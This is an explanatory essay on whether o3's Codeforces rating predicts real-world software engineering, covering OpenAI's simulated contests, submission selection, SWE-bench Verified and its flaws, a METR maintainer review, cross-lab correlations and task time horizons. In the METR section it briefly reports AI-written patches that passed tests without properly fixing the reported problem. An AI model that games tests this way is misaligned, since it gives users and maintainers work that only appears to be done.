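# Does o3's Codeforces rating predict real-world software engineering ability?

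## How OpenAI arrived at o3's Codeforces rating

o3 is a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to produce more text, that OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. At the announcement OpenAI estimated the model's rating on Codeforces at 2727. Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates the people who enter them, much as chess federations rate players. Very few contestants reach that level: OpenAI later put o3 among the top 200 active ones in the world.

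Most professional programmers spend their days fixing bugs, adding features and keeping large existing programs running, not solving contest problems. People disagree about whether a high contest rating predicts skill at that work. OpenAI has argued that the same reasoning ability serves both, while sceptics answer that contest problems are too short and too neatly specified to show it. Both arguments rely on o3's rating of 2727, so it matters how OpenAI calculated it.

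o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward for attempts that score well. Contest problems suit this training because a computer can check an attempt by running tests on it. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had increased the computing power for this stage about tenfold and had also trained o3 to use tools, such as a program for running code. Even on contest problems, o3 worked as an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. It wrote a solution, ran it and revised it.

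Nobody outside OpenAI could check the rating on the day it was announced, because the company had opened o3 only to applicants who wanted to test its safety. In *Live blog*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) copied the ratings from OpenAI's chart during the broadcast: 2727 for o3, 1891 for its predecessor o1, and between 1697 and 2073 for the smaller o3-mini, depending on how much reasoning it did. OpenAI used Codeforces as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models.

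### What a Codeforces rating measures

Codeforces has held contests several times a week since 2010. Contestants have up to about three hours to solve a set of short puzzles with every condition spelled out. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Given a list of up to 200 whole numbers, the program must count the ways to divide them into groups so that the gaps between the largest and smallest number in each group add up to no more than a given limit. The program has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. The obvious method processes the numbers one by one and keeps a running total, which can take billions of steps. A good contestant notices that the total can instead grow by the small gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order. The total then never has to exceed the limit, so about 40 million steps are enough.

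The site's grader runs each submitted program on hidden tests, and the program must pass all of them within the time and memory limits to be accepted. A correct solution earns more points the sooner it is submitted and loses some for each earlier rejected attempt. The points determine the contestant's rank. Nobody assesses whether the code is readable or easy for a colleague to extend.

Ratings turn those ranks into predictions. For contestants A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the standard formula is

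P(A ranks above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have an even chance of finishing higher, and only the difference between their ratings affects the odds. OpenAI's later paper gives o3 a rating of 2724. Against someone rated 2400, where the site's grandmaster title begins, the exponent is −324/400, or −0.81, and o3 would finish higher about 87% of the time. Against someone rated 3300, it would finish higher about 3.5% of the time. Problems are rated on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own.

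### Twelve simulated contests

o3 did not compete on Codeforces for its rating. The site had introduced a rule against AI tools in rated rounds in September 2024, although, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), it has no means of verifying that contestants comply. OpenAI simulated contests instead, and described how in an appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which it published in February 2025.

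The researchers used 12 contests for Division 1, the site's top division, some of which were also open to lower-rated contestants. All took place between December 2023 and August 2024, after o3's training data cut-off, and a search of that data found no copies of the problems. The contests had 102 problems, counting the easier and harder versions of a problem separately.

o3 generated 1,162 solutions to each problem, and a scoring function learned in training ranked them. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, ran each against the full set of tests, and counted the problem as solved if any passed.

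Scoring o3 was difficult because Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a computer can work on all the problems at once. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI then added up these scores for each contest and used the total to rank o3 among the actual participants.

In the last step, OpenAI applied the rating formula in reverse. It knew the human contestants' ratings and which of them o3 had beaten, so it searched for the o3 rating that made those wins and losses most likely, averaging so that contests with many participants did not dominate. For example, if every contestant were rated 2400, a model that finished above 87% of them would be rated about 2725. When the researchers tested the procedure on people, it recovered their known ratings.

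o3 came out at 2724, in the 99.8th percentile. It had solved 73 of the 102 problems, while the very best people solved more than 85% of those they faced.

### What the ten submissions conceal

Problem 1919 E, from a January 2024 contest, has a difficulty rating of 2600. Of o3's 1,162 solutions to it, six were correct. The chance that a single randomly chosen solution was correct (pass@1) was therefore about 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten was correct (pass@10) was about 5%. o3 still received credit for the problem after only one failed submission, because the scoring function ranked one of the six correct solutions near the top.

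OpenAI published these counts for every problem. A few of them:

| Problem | Difficulty | Correct solutions out of 1,162 | Chance with ten random submissions | Outcome with ranked submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 F | 2500 | 918 | 100% | solved at once |
| 2002 G | 3400 | 143 | 73% | solved after 1 failure |
| 1919 E | 2600 | 6 | 5% | solved after 1 failure |
| 1975 D | 1700 | 9 | 8% | solved after 3 failures |
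| 2002 F2 | 2800 | 7 | 6% | not solved |
| 1943 B | 2000 | 1 | 1% | not solved |

Across the whole table, someone who ran o3 once per problem would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems on average. Submitting ten randomly chosen solutions per problem would have raised that to about 62, and submitting ten chosen by ranking solved 73. The rating of 2724 therefore reflects o3 with heavy sampling and a good selection method.

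Selection alone raised the Codeforces rating of an earlier OpenAI system by about 400 points. The system was a version of o1 tuned for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school pupils, and it was rated 1807. Discarding solutions that failed the public sample tests raised this to 2092, and a full selection procedure that people had designed for contests raised it to 2214. OpenAI stresses that o3 needed no such hand-made procedure and had learned to check itself, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of its faster solution. That is a real advance, but o3's rating still relied on a learned ranking of 1,162 candidates, a step that is absent when the model gives a single answer.

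o3's results in the table are also uneven. By the rating formula, a person rated 2724 should fail a 2000-rated problem less than 2% of the time and solve a 3400-rated one about as rarely. o3 failed 1943 B, rated 2000, where all but one of its 1,162 solutions were wrong, but solved 2002 G, rated 3400, without much trouble.

### How the conditions differed from a real contest

Several of OpenAI's choices helped o3. It could write a thousand solutions to a problem and submit the most promising, which no person can do. Human contestants also see only the results of preliminary tests during the contest, so a program that looks accepted may fail later. o3 got the results of the full tests and could submit its next candidate if one failed. OpenAI replies that preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong and that o3 seldom needed many submissions. Its table supports the second point, since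 most of the problems o3 solved took only one submission.

The researchers also left out one contest because it included an interactive problem, which was inconvenient to grade. In such problems, the program must exchange messages with the grader. The omission probably helped o3. Zheng and colleagues later found that the rating of o4-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o3, dropped to around 1500 on interactive problems.

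Other choices put o3 at a disadvantage. Its ten submissions were independent, so it could not study a rejection and repair the program as a person would. Most importantly, OpenAI scored o3 using the median times of human solvers instead of its own. With enough computers working in parallel, o3 would have finished sooner than the human medians, and OpenAI states that o3's real thinking time would have produced a higher rating. Still, using the median times could hurt or help o3, because the median solver of an easy problem is slower than a 2700-rated contestant would be, while the median for a very hard problem comes only from the few people strong enough to solve it.

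### Three figures for one model

OpenAI has reported o3's Codeforces rating as 2727 in its announcement, 2724 in the February paper, and 2706 in a chart published with its later gpt-oss models. The paper tested an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through development, and OpenAI does not explain there why the rating differs by three points from the announcement. The 2706 rating is for the later version released to the public in April 2025, using tools. The same chart lists that version at 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects.

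These gaps are too small to matter. A contestant rated 21 points above another finishes higher 53% of the time. OpenAI's paper gives o1 a rating of 1673, while the chart at the o3 announcement gave it 1891, which suggests that test conditions can shift a rating by far more than these gaps.

### Doubts on Codeforces, and an outside test

Codeforces users noticed the discrepancy with o1 within hours. In a thread opened by the user Qingyu on the day of the announcement, several people who had paid for o1 reported that it failed problems well below its supposed level. One user calculated that o3, at its apparent speed, would spend an entire three-hour contest on the first problem, and another correctly guessed that it must be working in parallel. The most common demand was for a test in a live contest, which came later and with other models. An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the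 2025 world finals of the ICPC, the championship for university teams, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

raoxj (2024) raised a more technical objection in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*. Because quick solutions earn more points, a machine that solved easy problems in the first minute might reach a 2727 performance without solving anything near that difficulty. raoxj calculated how many problems such a machine would need to solve in eight recent contests. In the rounds reserved for Division 1, it was enough to always solve the 1600- and 1700-rated problems and to solve those rated 2100 to 2400 most of the time. raoxj still considered this extremely impressive.

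OpenAI's paper, published two months later, mostly resolved this worry. OpenAI had scored o3 using human solving times, and o3 had solved 11 of the 35 problems that the table rates at 2700 or above. The worry still applies to particular rounds, such as the last of the 12 contests, where o3 solved three problems, none rated above 2300.

The most thorough independent check was LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, whose team included olympiad medallists. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces and other leading contests as each appeared, before any solutions were online. Each model got one attempt per problem and no tools. The results do not include o3, but they do include o4-mini, which reached a rating of 2116 at its high reasoning setting, compared with the 2719 OpenAI had reported. It solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones (rated between 2000 and 3000)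 and none of the hard ones (rated above 3000). The medallists also examined 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by people of similar rating. The model had made more mistakes than the people in the idea behind the algorithm and fewer in writing the code.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to explain the 600-point gap. When they allowed o4-mini ten attempts at its medium setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They conjectured that tools accounted for most of the remaining gap of about 400 points, since a model that can run code can catch its own compilation errors and test a solution against a slow but reliable one. They probably overestimated the effect of tools. OpenAI ran its evaluations at the high setting, so some of the 400 points must come from longer reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares two other models with and without tools. At high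 effort, tools raised the larger model's rating from 2463 to 2622 and the smaller model's from 2230 to 2516, but at low effort they lowered the smaller model's rating.

The two sets of results conflict less than their headline numbers do. In OpenAI's table, about 33% of o3's individual solutions were correct on problems in LiveCodeBench Pro's medium difficulty band, and about 1% were correct on those in its hard band. o3 would therefore also have scored poorly on hard problems in a benchmark that allowed one attempt. Whether one attempt is the fairer test depends on how o3 will be used. Tools don't give it an unfair advantage, since every programmer has them. But a thousand attempts help only where something can pick out a good one, and a contest provides a strict grader that will check ten of them.

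AI systems have since far surpassed o3 in programming contests. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI system won an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe running a version of Nvidia's Nemotron unofficially at that year's IOI, under contest limits. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the top contestant scored 498.27.

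## The case that contest skill carries over to repository work

OpenAI's argument that o3's contest skill carries over to ordinary programming starts with how the model acquired that skill. Earlier systems relied heavily on procedures that people had designed. The two AlphaCode systems, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* cites as forerunners, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem and used one such procedure to pick ten. OpenAI did something similar with the version of o1 that it entered in the 2024 IOI. It split each problem into its scoring subtasks and generated 10,000 programs for each subtask. It then ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped those whose outputs matched, and ranked the groups using weights tuned on past olympiads. The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field.

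o3 later did much better on the same six problems with less machinery. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, generated about a thousand programs, and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, and a gold medal required about 360. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, through which o3 had learned to check its own work. If the gains came from a general ability to reason and to catch mistakes, they should also appear in other kinds of programming.

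OpenAI's best example is o3's habit of comparing a fast solution with a slow, simple one. The o3 code that OpenAI shows generates short random strings, runs both programs on them, and reports any string on which the answers differ. A programmer replacing an old routine with a faster one can do the same. The method helps less when there is no trusted slow version, or when the hard part is deciding what the program should do.

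OpenAI's claim that the training was general also calls for some caution. OpenAI does not list the tasks o3 practised on, and it says it used a set of mostly Division 2 Codeforces problems to track progress during training.

### From bug report to tested patch

OpenAI's main evidence from outside contests is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it released in August 2024 with the creators of an earlier one, SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the 500 tasks. Each began as an issue, usually a bug report, in one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone had already fixed the issue in a pull request, a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. An agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the project from before the fix, then finds and edits the relevant files. Its edits are called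 a patch.

One of the tasks comes from SymPy, a library for algebra. A user had reported that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Two sets of tests, which the agent can't see, decide whether a patch succeeds. The first set comes from the original pull request and fails on the old code. Here it runs kernS on the expression from the report and checks the answer. The second set passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards, which catches patches that break something else.

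Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required behavior that wasn't in the issue. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three developers per task, and the review eliminated 68% of the tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder.

### Two scores that rose together

OpenAI has published both contest and repository scores for four of its models. GPT-4o answers without a long chain of reasoning, and o1-preview was an early release of o1.

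| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 33.2% |
| o1-preview | 1258 | about 41% |
| o1 | 1673 | 48.9% |
| o3 | 2724 | 71.7% |

The last two percentages also appear in *o3*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong about the announcement. The figure for o1-preview is approximate because the first two gains in OpenAI's paper, 8.1 and 8.6 points, add up to one point more than the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

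At every step in the table, each 100-point gain in Codeforces rating came with a gain of about two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI concludes that better reasoning helps with "real-world tasks like software engineering".

But results from four models at one laboratory can't show that one skill produced the other. Each model had more reinforcement learning than the one before, and OpenAI may have included repository tasks (changes to an existing codebase) as well as contest problems. If so, both scores would have risen even if practice at one did nothing for the other. OpenAI's paper doesn't include a proper test, which would involve training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they practise on contest problems, then comparing them on repository tasks.

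The test conditions may also have differed between models. A model works on SWE-bench Verified through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report on the two models, states that models older than o3-mini ran in Agentless, a public scaffold, while the newer ones ran in an internal scaffold with editing and debugging tools. The paper does not specify which scaffold the early version of o3 used. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that GPT-4o scored 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. Some of o3's 22.8-point lead over o1 could therefore have come from better tools.

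The SWE-bench scores measure success on a single attempt (pass@1), although OpenAI writes in the paper that every model got "5 tries to generate a candidate patch". According to the system card, the extra tries in the Agentless runs were there in case the model produced an empty patch, and OpenAI averaged the success rate over all the non-empty patches. For the released o3, it averaged over four attempts per task. OpenAI also used no special selection method on this benchmark, so the SWE-bench score is closer to what an ordinary user would get than the Codeforces rating, which relied on ranking 1,162 candidates per problem.

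The paper includes a second test of practical programming, HackerRank Astra. It has 65 projects, many involving several files and common web frameworks, and the model gets no sample tests. o1 completed 63.9% on the first attempt, about 3 points more than o1-preview, which had beaten GPT-4o by about 10. On Codeforces, o1 gained 415 rating points over o1-preview, which had gained 450 over GPT-4o, so the gain on Astra shrank much more than the gain in rating. The paper's text gives no Astra result for o3, so SWE-bench Verified is its only evidence that o3 in particular was better at software engineering.

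### Pull requests, freelance jobs and research code

The system card's other results for o3 are mixed. In one test, OpenAI took pull requests written by its employees, gave the model the codebase as it stood before each one and a written description of the change, and graded the result with hidden tests. o3 succeeded on 44% of these tasks and o4-mini on 39%. This is good evidence of practical ability because the code was private, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

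o3-mini did poorly on the same test. OpenAI suspects that it followed instructions badly and got confused about the format for calling tools. Yet at the December 2024 announcement, OpenAI had rated o3-mini as high as 2073 on Codeforces, above o1. A model can evidently be strong at algorithms and still fail at repository work for reasons that have nothing to do with algorithms.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, the version of o3 that OpenAI was preparing to release earned $86,100 out of a possible $453,800. A variant with web access and without safety refusals completed 55% of the coding jobs, the best result at the time, but earned only $76,250. It presumably did better on low-paying jobs than on high-paying ones.

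The transfer argument is hardest to reconcile with the results of PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. o3 scored 18% and o1 scored 23%, even though o3's Codeforces rating was about a thousand points higher. OpenAI considers o3 competent at well-specified coding tasks but poor at more open-ended ones. It also cautions that its job interview questions, on which o3 was nearly perfect, take about an hour, while real research projects take months.

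### A sceptic changes his mind

Some programmers found o3 impressive on their own work. Pavel Panchekha, a programming researcher who teaches at the University of Utah, describes himself in *ChatGPT o3 is the Real Deal* as a long-time sceptic who had rarely used language models for programming. He tried o3 on three kinds of task in the week or so after its release.

The first was improving existing code. When Panchekha asked o3 to rewrite messy files, he understood the result no better than the original. Asking for advice worked well. He tried five of its ten suggestions for a file that a colleague had written, and kept three. He also liked one of its ideas for speeding up his own code enough to implement it immediately, but it made no difference.

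He then gave o3 the exercises from his undergraduate course on building a web browser. o3 solved the four exercises for the first chapter in two, two, three and one attempts, and Panchekha pasted in the test results after each failure. The last task was a month-long graduate project to build a tool that proves small programs correct. In about two hours, o3 and o4-mini wrote some 350 lines that covered roughly the first half. Panchekha thought the whole project would have taken him several days. He had to find one serious bug himself and judged the code "bad but comparable to student code".

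This is one person's experience, but it is more informative than a score because Panchekha read the code and reported where it fell short. o3 did best on a coursework project that he had divided into clear steps, which he notes made it unusually tidy. He was still unwilling to let o3 work freely on his own codebases.

### An hour's work for an engineer

Commenters in the LessWrong thread disagreed about how much o3's SWE-bench Verified result showed. One called o3's improvement over o1 significant but not "much of a qualitative improvement". Another said that about 90% of the tasks should take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that far more people can become experienced engineers than can reach the top 200 on Codeforces. A reply said that fixing real bugs, even ones that take under an hour, had been hard for computers until very recently.

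Both points are fair. The reply shows that o3 was a real advance on earlier software, but the objection is about what the Codeforces rating adds. A model could rank among the world's best contestants and still be an average or below-average engineer.

Most of the tasks are small, according to Brand and Denain's figures. The developers who reviewed the tasks estimated that 39% would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. The quickest fixes changed an average of five lines of code. Bug fixes make up 87% of the benchmark, and nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

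The time estimates may be too low, however. Brand and Denain cite a small trial in which four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to revise all the estimates, but finding the right five lines to change in a large program can clearly take much longer than typing them.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch may pass the tests even though no project would accept it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of this in March 2026. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models released between mid-2024 and late 2025; none came from o3.

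Maintainers have their own tastes, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

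Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their pull requests after feedback. The human patches had already been through that process. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. On the other hand, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although a real project would often have required tests.

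If the same gap applied to o3, its 71.7% would fall to about 48%, but this is a rough guess because o3's gap may have been larger or smaller. The study is more relevant to the link between the two benchmarks. Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified both grade code by hidden tests and don't measure whether a colleague would want to maintain it, so some of the agreement between o3's scores may reflect the shared grading method.

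### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, which the company helped create. The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. Another task describes one bug in SymPy, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

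O3's score probably understated its ability because of these flaws. The 82 tasks OpenAI counted are about 16% of the benchmark, so if all of them were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%. Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate, between 5% and 10% of the benchmark, after examining 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed.

The other problem pushes scores up. Models may have seen the answers in training, because the projects and their fixes are public and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of particular tasks or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 recalled one exact code change from a short hint. OpenAI did not report the same test for o3, so it is unclear how much memory contributed to its 71.7%. Memory is less of a concern for the Codeforces rating, because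 OpenAI used only contests held after o3's training data ended. Still, o3's large improvement over o1 on the benchmark is hard to attribute entirely to memory, and it took place well below the benchmark's ceiling, where flawed tests matter less.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too, and calls for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Epoch AI's results page *SWE-bench Verified*, whose change log runs to March 2026, covers the 484 tasks that run reliably on Epoch AI's computers and carries the label "Flawed".

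## The case that the rating overstates what o3 could do

In the LessWrong thread *o3*, which Zach Stein-Perlman opened on the day of the announcement, most of the doubters accepted OpenAI's numbers but questioned how widely the underlying skill would apply. One commenter asked whether it would extend to real-world work or stay "limited to the domain of extremely well-posed problems". A well-posed problem includes all the relevant information and has an answer that a computer can check.

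The commenter cited o3's price as evidence. Its best result on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, had cost thousands of dollars per task, which suggested a brute-force search through many attempts. Such a search helps only where wrong answers are easy to recognise. Codeforces has a strict grader to do this, but a company that wants a new feature in its payroll software does not, so an employee would have to read the attempts.

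The same objection applies to training, where tests supply the reward. A commenter in *o3* argued that a model trained this way learns to avoid steps that the tests would reject, which helps little with a plan that no program can verify. The commenter thought a model could get around this by grading its own ideas on questions with less clear-cut answers, or that practice at maths and programming could give it a general sense of which lines of reasoning are promising. But o1 had shown little sign of either. It was far ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at maths but not much better at other things.

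Other commenters thought reliability was the bottleneck. o3 could fail more than a quarter of its contest problems and still rank near the top, because contests reward whoever solves the most. Errors matter more in a job because they accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, but doesn't notice its mistakes, would complete a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time.

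The bluntest commenter wrote that "the codeforces ELO doesn't mean anything", since earlier models also had good scores and nobody took them for mid-level engineers. Someone replied that benchmark scores don't translate directly into real-world ability but still showed o3 to be much more powerful than its predecessors. The reply is right, because a rating can show that a model has improved even if it is a poor guide to how good an engineer the model is.

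### Was it brute force?

Several replies challenged the brute-force explanation. One pointed out that o3 had also run on ARC-AGI at a cheaper setting, with six attempts and a cost of about $20 per task, and had still done much better than o1. Another compared o3 to Deep Blue, the chess computer that, whatever one thinks of its method, beat Garry Kasparov by checking 200 million moves per second. But the same commenter noted that brute force had failed in the board game Go, where the possibilities multiply faster, and suspected that they multiply faster still in open-ended work.

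The explanation is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, as one reply noted. OpenAI's score there was for single attempts.

People also disagreed about whether software engineering is well-posed. On the EA Forum, the commenter Hawk.Yang listed it among the fields with clear, verifiable feedback. On LessWrong, someone objected that a coding request doesn't come with exhaustive formal requirements. Both are partly right, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

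One commenter who regularly built side projects with AI said models could handle tasks nobody had done before but lost track of large projects. The commenter guessed that o3 would raise that limit but still not be ready for complex projects.

### A security company's experience

Dean Valentine's *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025) describes what happened when a start-up tried each new model on real code. Since June 2024, Valentine and three friends had been building a tool that searches large codebases for security flaws. The model has to navigate a program too large to read at once. It is given no specification, so it has to work out what the program is supposed to protect and understand the code well enough to find where that protection fails.

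Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the tool immediately, and Sonnet's two successors helped a little. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference to the company's internal test results or to its developers' success in finding bugs. Valentine concluded that the reported gains were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality", and had heard much the same from other founders.

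Valentine suspected that some labs had trained on the test answers, but doubted that this was the only explanation. Benchmarks, like exams, consist of short puzzles that don't require remembering what happened half an hour earlier. The models also followed instructions poorly. When the company asked them to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a live service, they still reported harmless code as dangerous.

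The post dates from March 2025, a month before OpenAI released o3, so it is evidence about o3's predecessors. The company's tests are private, and its software may have suited some models better than others. One reader who worked on the same problem replied that they had seen the same pattern but weren't sure whether the reasoning models were at fault or needed different prompts. A Google DeepMind employee replied that they thought benchmarks had once predicted usefulness reasonably well but mostly no longer did, presumably because laboratories optimise for them, and that they expected agent benchmarks to stay useful for longer.

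### Six models from three laboratories

OpenAI's four models had shown contest ratings and repository scores rising together. The pattern looks different when other laboratories' models are included. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives both scores for six models:

| Model | Laboratory | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
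| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 717 | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 759 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 1134 | 42.0% |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 1820 | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2029 | 49.2% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2061 | 48.9% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest rating and the highest repository score. Claude would finish above DeepSeek-R1 in only about one contest in 1,900 according to the rating formula, but Claude fixed slightly more bugs.

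The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. For ratings x and repository scores y, with averages x̄ = 1420 and ȳ = 45.2,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²) = 4,577 / √(1,954,688 × 125.2) ≈ 0.29

The correlation is weak and depends heavily on one model, Claude, without which r rises to 0.85. With only six models in the table, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are too few to establish how strong the relationship is in general. They do show that a model can be good at repository work with almost no contest skill.

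Among the five models other than Claude, 100 extra rating points go with about 0.7 more percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a third of the rate in OpenAI's series. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a closer comparison, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. R1's rating is 895 points higher than V3's and its SWE-bench Verified score is 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.8 per 100 rating points. If contest skill had driven OpenAI's gains in repository work, DeepSeek should have made similar gains. Its gains were smaller, which makes it more likely that better tools or practice on repository tasks produced part of OpenAI's steeper rise.

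The scores are quite noisy. The six models may have used different scaffolds, and o1's rating is nearly 400 points higher here than in OpenAI's paper.

### One ability or several

Larger collections of scores support OpenAI's view more. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* measures how similarly 17 benchmarks rank the same models, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, or 0.68 when they belong to different categories. But some of this agreement comes from progress over time. In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

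Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left after removing this general progress. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The first component captures about half of the variation. It gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, including science questions (0.30), a maths contest (0.28) and SWE-bench Verified (0.23), so a model that is good at one tends to be good at the others.

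The next component is small and borderline significant. It gives positive weight to benchmarks in which an agent does office work, operates a computer or builds a factory in a video game, and its largest negative weights are on visual tasks and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, led by two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o4-mini is among the five lowest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high score fits its odd position in DeepSeek's table.

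The results don't justify calling this a scale from contest skill to practical skill, because GPT-4o is also near the bottom despite being poor at contest problems, and Codeforces isn't among the main benchmarks in either component. The analysis also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. There may be one deep ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be training models separately for each skill because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. A high Codeforces rating predicts that o3 is good at engineering under the first explanation, but under the second only if OpenAI also trained it for engineering. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second.

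### How long a task o3 could finish

None of these comparisons accounts for how long a job takes. The 12 contests OpenAI simulated averaged eight or nine problems each. Someone who spent three hours attempting every problem in one contest would have about 20 minutes for each, while a programmer may spend days on one change.

METR measures this with what it calls a time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and security tasks, and for most tasks uses the average time of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the chance of success is

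p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log2(h/t)))

When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. The slope b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

METR estimated o3's horizon at roughly 1.5 hours in April 2025, compared with 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. With b set to 0.6 for both models, the formula gives these illustrative success rates:

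| Time a person needs | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 82% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 48% |
| 6 hours | 23% | 16% |

o3 was the better model at every length, and it would still have failed most tasks that took a person a working day. The curve also gives some substance to the worry about reliability. On the same assumptions, o3 would have reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 18 minutes, and 95% on tasks of about three minutes.

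A Codeforces rating measures success only on short problems. Two models could do equally well on 20-minute problems and very differently on six-hour ones if one model's success rate fell faster as tasks got longer.

With this horizon, o3 could still have succeeded every time on some 90-minute tasks and failed every time on others. METR found this pattern in GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

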